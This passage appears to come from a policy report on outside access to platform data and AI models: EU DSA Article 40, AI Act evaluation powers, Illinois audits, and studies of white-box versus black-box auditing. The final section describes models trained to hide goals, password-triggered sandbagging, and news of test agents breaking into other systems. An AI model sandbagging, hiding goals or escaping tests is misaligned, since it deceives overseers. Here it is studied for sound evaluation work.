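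Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has more complete records in some respects, including how many times people viewed a post, but access is harder to get. Researchers apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan, which checks that they work for an academic or nonprofit institution, so most newsrooms do not qualify. Those who want to analyse posts with code do it on a remote computer, from which they can normally take results but not the posts. This restriction protects users who later delete a post, but a reader who doubts a finding has to go through the same application to check it.

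Twitter (now X) gave academics generous free access to its data until 2023. A few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it ended that programme and began to charge thousands of dollars a month. In both cases the owner's priorities changed, so researchers lost a tool they had built projects around. Researchers had no legal right to Twitter's data, but by the time CrowdTangle closed, a right to public data had taken effect in the EU.

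### Two rights in one article

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes special duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These duties include assessing the "systemic risks" that a service creates, such as harm to elections, public health or children (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 gives outside researchers two different rights to study the same risks.

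Article 40(12) covers public data, meaning whatever a visitor could see on the platform. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* gives the number of likes or comments on a post as an example. Researchers want this data in bulk because nobody can copy millions of posts by hand. The platform decides which researchers qualify and must give them access "without undue delay".

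Article 40(4) covers data that the public never sees, and a government regulator decides who gets access to it. A researcher approved under this procedure for a particular project is called a vetted researcher. The right became usable on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act came into force, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). A delegated act is a detailed regulation that the European Commission writes under powers in the main law.

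The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may request. They include histories of what users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares them.

### A request for internal data, step by step

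Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether Instagram recommends more posts about extreme dieting to teenage girls who have already looked at a few. She begins with Instagram's data catalogue. Each platform must publish a catalogue that describes the data it holds and suggests how researchers might access them. The catalogue should cover in particular data related to risks the platform itself has identified. It need not be complete, and she may ask for data it omits.

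She then applies through the Commission's portal. Everyone on her team has to show that they are affiliated with a university or another research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. She also discloses her funding, explains why she needs each kind of data, and describes how she will protect the data.

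Each EU country has a regulator for this law, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its European base decides on access requests. For Meta, X, TikTok and Google this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, so it handles most of the important requests in Europe. The psychologist can apply to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, but the Irish one makes the final decision.

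If the coordinator approves, it sends Meta a reasoned request naming the data, the dates of access and the conditions, and publishes a summary. It may let the psychologist download the data or require her to work in a secure processing environment run by Meta or a third party. The operator must give every researcher an individual login, restrict each to the approved data, log what they do, prevent them from copying or removing data without permission, and provide enough computing power for the project.

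Meta must supply documentation, such as codebooks that explain what each field means. It may not forbid standard analytical tools or impose its own rules on storage and deletion unless the request allows it.

Meta has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. If Meta argued that the data would reveal how its recommendation formula weighs different signals, the coordinator would consider how well Meta had supported the claim, how likely and severe the harm was, and whether the conditions already in the request prevented it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets access, for example by moving the analysis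 into a secure environment, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

If Meta disagrees with the answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can refuse to take part, and the mediator cannot impose a decision on it. Either side can go to court at any point.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request to the platform or reject the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
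| Object | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the objection | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the dispute would end after about 233 days, nearly as long as an American contractor waits for a Top Secret clearance. A platform could delay for many of those days without refusing outright. Still, it would have to give reasons to an official who could reject them, which Facebook never had to do when it delayed the link dataset.

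### Refusals, fines and courts

The best-documented disputes concern public data, for which the platform screens applicants. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) identifies three violations: misleading blue check marks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers. The Commission addressed the decision to three companies and to Elon Musk personally, because he controls them.

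The Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of research applications, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, note that anyone could get equivalent access by paying X $5,000 a month. Because X sold this access to other customers, the need to protect confidential information cannot explain most of the refusals.

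Among other methods, X demanded proof that the data could serve only research into systemic risks. The Commission rejected this demand, comparing it to asking for proof that flour, butter and eggs can make only one cake, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digital Services Act*. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay and confirmed that eligible researchers may scrape, or automatically copy, public pages without asking the platform first. Scraping gives researchers a second source to compare with the platform's data, like the one that exposed the missing Facebook users.

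Researchers have also gone to court. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted X's data to study online debate before Hungary's 2026 election. On 17 February a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data without quotas until the end of June. The court treated Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce where they are based, without waiting for the European Commission to act.

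An earlier case by the same group, about a German election, failed because the judges thought the group had waited too long to claim urgency. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain that German courts expect applicants for an emergency order to act within one or two months. A researcher who answers a platform's questions for two months, until the delay becomes unlawful under the Commission's reasoning, may by then have lost the chance of an emergency order.

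X eventually offered to stop banning scraping by eligible researchers in its terms, rebuild its vetting, and make access free. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the change will last and suspects that X mainly wants to avoid daily penalties. He cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms in which X had given no applicant direct access.

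In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, but it has not fined either company for restricting researchers. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding, which can lead to a fine or binding commitments. Meta made such commitments in November 2026, but only about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that a separate investigation, into the lack of a real-time tool for monitoring elections, continues. The Commission opened it in April 2024, after Meta had announced that it would close CrowdTangle but before it did so.

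These cases suggest that a legal right does not solve the problem of access. Researchers spent years on applications that led nowhere, even though platforms can be fined up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. Politics adds to the uncertainty. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission adopted the delegated act shortly before a deadline in trade talks with the United States, home to many of the platforms. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

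Researchers now have remedies that they lacked when Twitter ended free access. The two parts of Article 40 differ in who screens applicants. The company screens them for public data, and X rejected nearly everyone. A regulator screens them for internal data, which are far more sensitive, so a platform can dispute a request but cannot ignore the person who made it. It will not be clear whether that works better until requests for internal data have gone through the whole procedure.

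### User records and AI systems

Article 40's catalogue and its treatment of trade secrets would suit AI evaluation with little change. A developer could publish a list of its saved checkpoints, internal test results and monitoring records without revealing their contents, so evaluators would know what to ask for. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research to protect its intellectual property. Under a rule like the EU's, OpenAI would have to propose another way for Apollo to see the information, and someone other than OpenAI would decide whether the objection was sound.

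The biggest difference is that platform researchers mostly want records of what happened, whereas AI evaluators mostly want to do something to the system and watch the result. Under the delegated act, a platform can properly object that the requested data do not exist. The psychologist could get the results of an experiment that Instagram has already run, but she could not make Instagram run hers. The 2020 election team could have its own experiments run because Meta had agreed to them. Working by permission gave that team a more powerful method than the legal right provides, but less independence.

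This limit would be severe for an AI evaluator. A right to data could cover training records, incident reports and old test results, which already exist. Activations on new prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned on the evaluator's examples would have to be created, so a law for AI, like a contract, would also have to grant a right to run and alter the model.

Statistical protection also works poorly for AI evaluation. Noise in the Facebook counts did little harm to studies of the habits of millions of people, because the errors cancelled out. But an evaluator checking whether a model ever tried to disable its monitoring may need to read the one transcript in which it did, which an average over millions would hide.

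The act's timing is also a problem for AI. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, which is tolerable for a study of a platform that will still be running a year later, but an AI developer may replace a model in less time. The act applies only to services that already have a very large public audience, so it offers no way to examine a model before release, when finding a dangerous ability would be most useful.

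ChatGPT is the first AI service to come under Article 40. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web to answer a question. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duty to share data applies to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, and the Irish coordinator will help supervise it.

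A vetted researcher might then ask which news sites ChatGPT cites when users ask about an election, or what OpenAI's own tests showed when it changed how answers rank their sources. The act was written for requests much like these. A request for the model's activations would be much harder to win. It resembles none of the delegated act's examples, though the list is open-ended, and OpenAI could argue with some force that disclosing the activations would expose trade secrets. The Commission can itself investigate how ChatGPT works. A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers other examinations of the underlying models, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two laws' duties do not fit together neatly.

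## Laws and accords that open AI models to outside examination

Researchers using the Digital Services Act can ask a platform for its records but cannot make it run an experiment. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had stronger powers over AI models since 2 August 2026. It can make a developer open a model for testing and fine one that refuses.

The argument for compelling access is that a company can otherwise withdraw it or choose who receives it. In May 2026, OpenAI offered to let the Commission examine GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic had not agreed to do the same with Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability worried European officials. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European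 Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said only that officials would secure access from August if they needed it. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so persuasion had some effect, but the company still decided who could examine the model and when.

Competition strengthens the argument for legal requirements. A developer that opens its records while its rivals keep theirs closed bears the expense and embarrassment alone, whereas a law puts all of them in the same position. Without a penalty, companies may also ignore existing requirements. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the AI Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

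### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules.

The European Commission says the Office prefers to begin with informal talks and uses its formal powers only if they fail. The first of these powers is a request for information under *Article 91*, which lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

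The second power is to evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then request access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

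The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, spells out the technical means of access. They include access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use. In a language model, that should cover reading and changing activations. Access can be as broad as any employee's.

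Each decision to examine a model must name the tools, the components and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, since a slow connection can make a test impractical even when access is granted. At 100 tokens a second, for example, an evaluator would wait almost 58 days for 100,000 replies of 5,000 tokens each.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the examiners do, as far as the evaluation requires. This protects the examiners' test questions. But developers use access logs to detect someone copying the weights, so the two sides will probably disagree about which logs to switch off.

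Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the European market if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement.

### Experts and secrets

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer. It must also review the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under examination, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, and METR also has one with Anthropic. These agreements would not automatically disqualify them, but the evaluators who know these companies best would have the most contracts for the Commission to review.

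A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one, much like the owner of restricted software in an American defence contract. In response to an objection, the Commission ends the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The main secrecy duty is in Article 78 (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*), which requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Experts must also maintain their own security protocols throughout their appointment and observe the same professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after they leave.

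Developers can cite the words "strictly necessary" to contest a broad demand. In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that disclosure of trade secrets had to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A developer could similarly argue that an examiner who can read activations through an interface does not need the weights.

Formal proceedings give more people access to confidential documents. A developer facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's records or an evaluator's unpublished test questions. Under the regulation, normally only named outside lawyers and technical experts see the full documents, and they may not pass them on to the developer. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors. The Commission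 can also require whoever supplied a document to mark its secrets, and may treat the document as not confidential if the supplier does not. American contractors run a similar risk when they deliver software without a legend restricting its use.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 91 and 92 give rights to the Commission, not to independent evaluators. Evaluators rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* notes that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and model access.

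Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its raw reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply.

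The code also protects evaluators. Developers promise not to train on an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving customers' data alone. Developers can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days.

The promises are weaker on how deep access must go. The code does not define "appropriate" access, so a signatory could refuse to allow fine-tuning or share activations and still claim to comply.

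### Requests, but no evaluation yet

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

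One set of requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. These requests covered security, the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Another set concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Office had enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That guidance could clarify what counts as "appropriate" access.

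The Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe.

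In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This supports the case for direct examination, because written requests cannot uncover an incident that the developer itself has missed.

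In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

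One obstacle to an evaluation is legal. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers dispute whether the act covers incidents during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat these incidents as failures of risk assessment instead. If a court rejects that argument, the Commission could examine released models but might have no power over unreleased ones.

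The other obstacle is a shortage of staff. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is fewer than four for each of the ten companies that received the safety requests, while METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The Commission will probably need outside experts for any large evaluation.

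### State audits in America

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The act also requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so the audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, which none of OpenAI's embedded pilots does.

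Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer can forbid them to copy or remove documents, restrict their notes, make them read on its premises, and bind them to confidentiality, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These restrictions must be reasonable, so a developer could not, for example, give an auditor only one hour to read a thousand pages.

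The word "materials" fits documents better than experiments. An auditor could probably demand the results of a sandbagging test, but it is less clear that she could demand a helpful-only model to rerun the test.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the software supplier Carahsoft. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

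DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report. The developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general might still obtain it in an investigation. Until then, only the developer and its auditor know what was redacted. Information can also come from employees, because the act requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and gives staff access to a state hotline.

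When Illinois acted, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on developers' own published plans and incident reports. California legislators have taken up two other ideas. The 2025 text of SB 813 lets the state approve private bodies that certify AI models, and gives developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Each body writes a plan for how it will audit developers, and developers who dislike the terms can forgo certification. The 2025 text of AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and a channel for complaints about them, but gives auditors no right of access.

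DLA Piper reports that two federal legislators from opposite parties released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, one of several proposals for independent audits outside Illinois.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

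The accord may still change what companies do, because a chief executive who publicly signed it would find it awkward to have no auditor a year later. But if a company withholds its training records, its auditor can only resign or complain.

| Instrument | Who may look | At what | Secrecy duty | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission staff and the experts it appoints | The model, through interfaces, source code, weights or hosting computers | Article 78 and professional secrecy | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
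| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators | Most capable version, raw reasoning, version with fewest safeguards | Terms agreed with the developer | None directly, but the Commission may look more closely |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer's security protocols and confidentiality terms | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
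| California SB 813, 2025 text | Private bodies the state approves | What each body's plan requires | – | No certificate |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | – | – | – |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | What the company agrees to show | Terms agreed with the company | None |

### Objections to compelling access now

Opponents of early rules worry that a law will preserve weak evaluation methods. If legislators had specified evaluators' access in 2023, they would probably have written "prompts and replies", and a developer could now refuse to share checkpoints because the law didn't mention them. Virkkunen herself acknowledged that evaluation is also getting harder as models improve.

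The EU has largely avoided this problem by stating what an evaluation is for and specifying the tools separately in each decision. As a result, developers cannot know in advance whether officials will ask for an interface or the weights.

The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but OpenAI says none yet exist for embedded evaluations of AI. Scott Wisor, whose nonprofit Secure AI Project supported the bill, says developers could hire the four big accounting firms, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. These firms are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but they have much less experience judging whether a test for deception works. A developer could therefore pass every year by faithfully following a poor safety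 plan. The 2028 start leaves evaluators some time to write better standards.

A law also cannot compel people to be frank. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, but an engineer who expected a fine to follow might stop mentioning odd results and refer questions to the legal department. Compelled access could therefore crowd out frank conversation, which is more useful. This is a serious worry for evaluators who rely on talking to staff, but much less so for those who run tests on the model.

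The remaining objection is that confidential information is more likely to leak when more organizations hold it, and regulators do have leaks. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems and taken confidential documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online the following month. The companies had been required to submit them to sell the vaccine in the EU.

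How much this counts against compulsion depends on whether copies leave the developer's offices. An Illinois auditor may have to read everything there, and the Commission can choose to examine a model there too, so neither needs to hold a copy. If the Commission demanded the weights, it would have to guard them as well as the developer does, and its duty to delete them afterwards would not help if someone had already stolen them.

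## Does deeper access find what shallow access misses?

The European Commission can now demand a model's weights, and METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Such access is worth the effort and the added risk of a leak only if it helps evaluators find problems they would not have found from prompts and replies alone.

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that deeper access would find problems that shallow access misses. At the time, outsiders who tested proprietary models mostly just queried them. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the questions can hide a flaw without fixing it. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

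Gradients had already proved useful indirectly. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that prompting can reveal a failure, but no finite number of good answers can prove that no failures exist. Understanding a model's internal workings could in principle rule a failure out, but researchers had reached that level of understanding only for simple tasks.

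They conceded that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and that prompts written by people were among the most effective. Their paper is mostly a survey of techniques. It makes a good case that deeper access allows more kinds of test, but it can't show how often those tests lead evaluators to a better verdict. To measure that, researchers need models whose flaws they already know.

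### Four teams and a hidden goal

Researchers get models with known flaws by planting the flaws themselves. In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to misbehave, and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to find out how it misbehaves.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in March 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its replies, and reward models have known biases. The red team trained a model to exploit those biases and then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Four blue teams investigated. The three that had the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

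According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separately labelled features, could recover the model's goal.

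The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The data were also unusually revealing, because the red team had planted the goal partly with invented documents that described the biases, and a team could find these by searching the data. A flaw that arose by accident would rarely leave such clear evidence.

### Sandbagging and fine-tuning

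The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Unlike earlier games, this one included honest models built to look suspicious, which made it riskier for blue teams to suspect everything.

To make each sandbagger, the red team trained a large model to imitate a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. The password for the model called Cedar was a string of tokens that the original model had never used. Oak's was a two-space indentation in the tool instructions, which unlocked its full hacking ability, while the usual four spaces suppressed it. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. The red team also gave two of the honest models strange habits, and padded the third, a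 small model, with layers that did nothing so that it looked like a large one.

The blue team, also three or four people, had the weights throughout, but the rules limited its methods. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. A verdict counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for an honest one.

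| Model | What the red team had done | Suspicion before fine-tuning | Suspicion after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

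The blue team initially judged one of the five models correctly, and two in the end. In its early report, based mainly on prompts and transcripts, the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it on a weaker model's answers. Some honest models also improved more than Cedar did when the blue team varied the prompts.

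The probes pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team could not reliably tell the real signals from the false ones, so it gave the probes little weight.

The team changed its mind about Cedar after fine-tuning it. For each test, the team trained Cedar repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and one solution is too little to teach it much. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had sandbagged most.

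The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's hacking tasks. In a later experiment, fine-tuning on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed Oak, although the password raised the score by only 13. Fine-tuning also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on a science test. A jump after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, but fine-tuning was very good at bringing out whatever ability a model had. Finding dangerous abilities usually matters more to an evaluator than knowing why the model hid them.

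This evidence comes from one blue team. The red team could train the sandbagging directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might, so no written reasoning revealed it, unlike when Apollo tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the rules barred the red team from training its models against probes. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers with transcripts and prompts alone and cleared all three honest models. Prompts may be enough when nobody has worked hard to hide the flaw.

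### When prompts do as well or better

A human blue team can play only a few games. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

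With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One was prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in the third, it continues raw text outside any conversation. In each case a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

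Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool, which alters activations to push a model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

How much white-box tools helped the agent depended on the behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, and on one version the agent noticed this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent made these models write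 the user's message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and this clue led it to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The agent, a small Claude model, was part of the problem, and a better investigator might have got more out of the same autoencoder. In one case the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming competitions, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of cheating on programming tests. The agent asked some general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

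The black-box tools that performed best also need more access than a chat window provides. An evaluator has to control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the speakers, and many commercial services add those markers themselves. A developer could not use these results to justify giving evaluators only its public product.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found one reason white-box tools help in some games but not others. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. They taught a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a false one that named unrelated factors. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict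 others.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for the reason worked as well as any white-box tool, or better. When the explanation was missing or false, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

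Here *I* measures how much the tool's output adds to what the examples and the model's explanation already reveal about its next decision. If the explanation is true and complete, *I* is zero and internal access will not help. *I* can be larger for models that mislead evaluators, which are the ones evaluators worry about most. But the tools helped little even in a simple setting designed to suit them.

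Other studies also found mixed results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), white-box tools extracted secrets that plain questions did not, but prefilling worked even better on direct questions, partly because the models' activations contained the secret in only a fraction of their replies. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in medical reasoning. All three white-box methods helped an AI auditor find a bias about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding a bias about age.

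Planted flaws may make white-box tools look better than they are, because training a model on one narrow subject tends to leave concentrated traces in its activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

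They then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations had succeeded in earlier games but didn't improve the agent's predictions. Replacing the agent with models from two other companies gave the same result, and so did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better settings.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, and the behaviour was already visible in the conversation, so their study doesn't test whether white-box tools can find something hidden. It does show that an evaluator who has noticed something odd can often explain it by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. A complete investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports no clear gains from activation oracles and calls developing better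 tools an open challenge.

### Reading the training data

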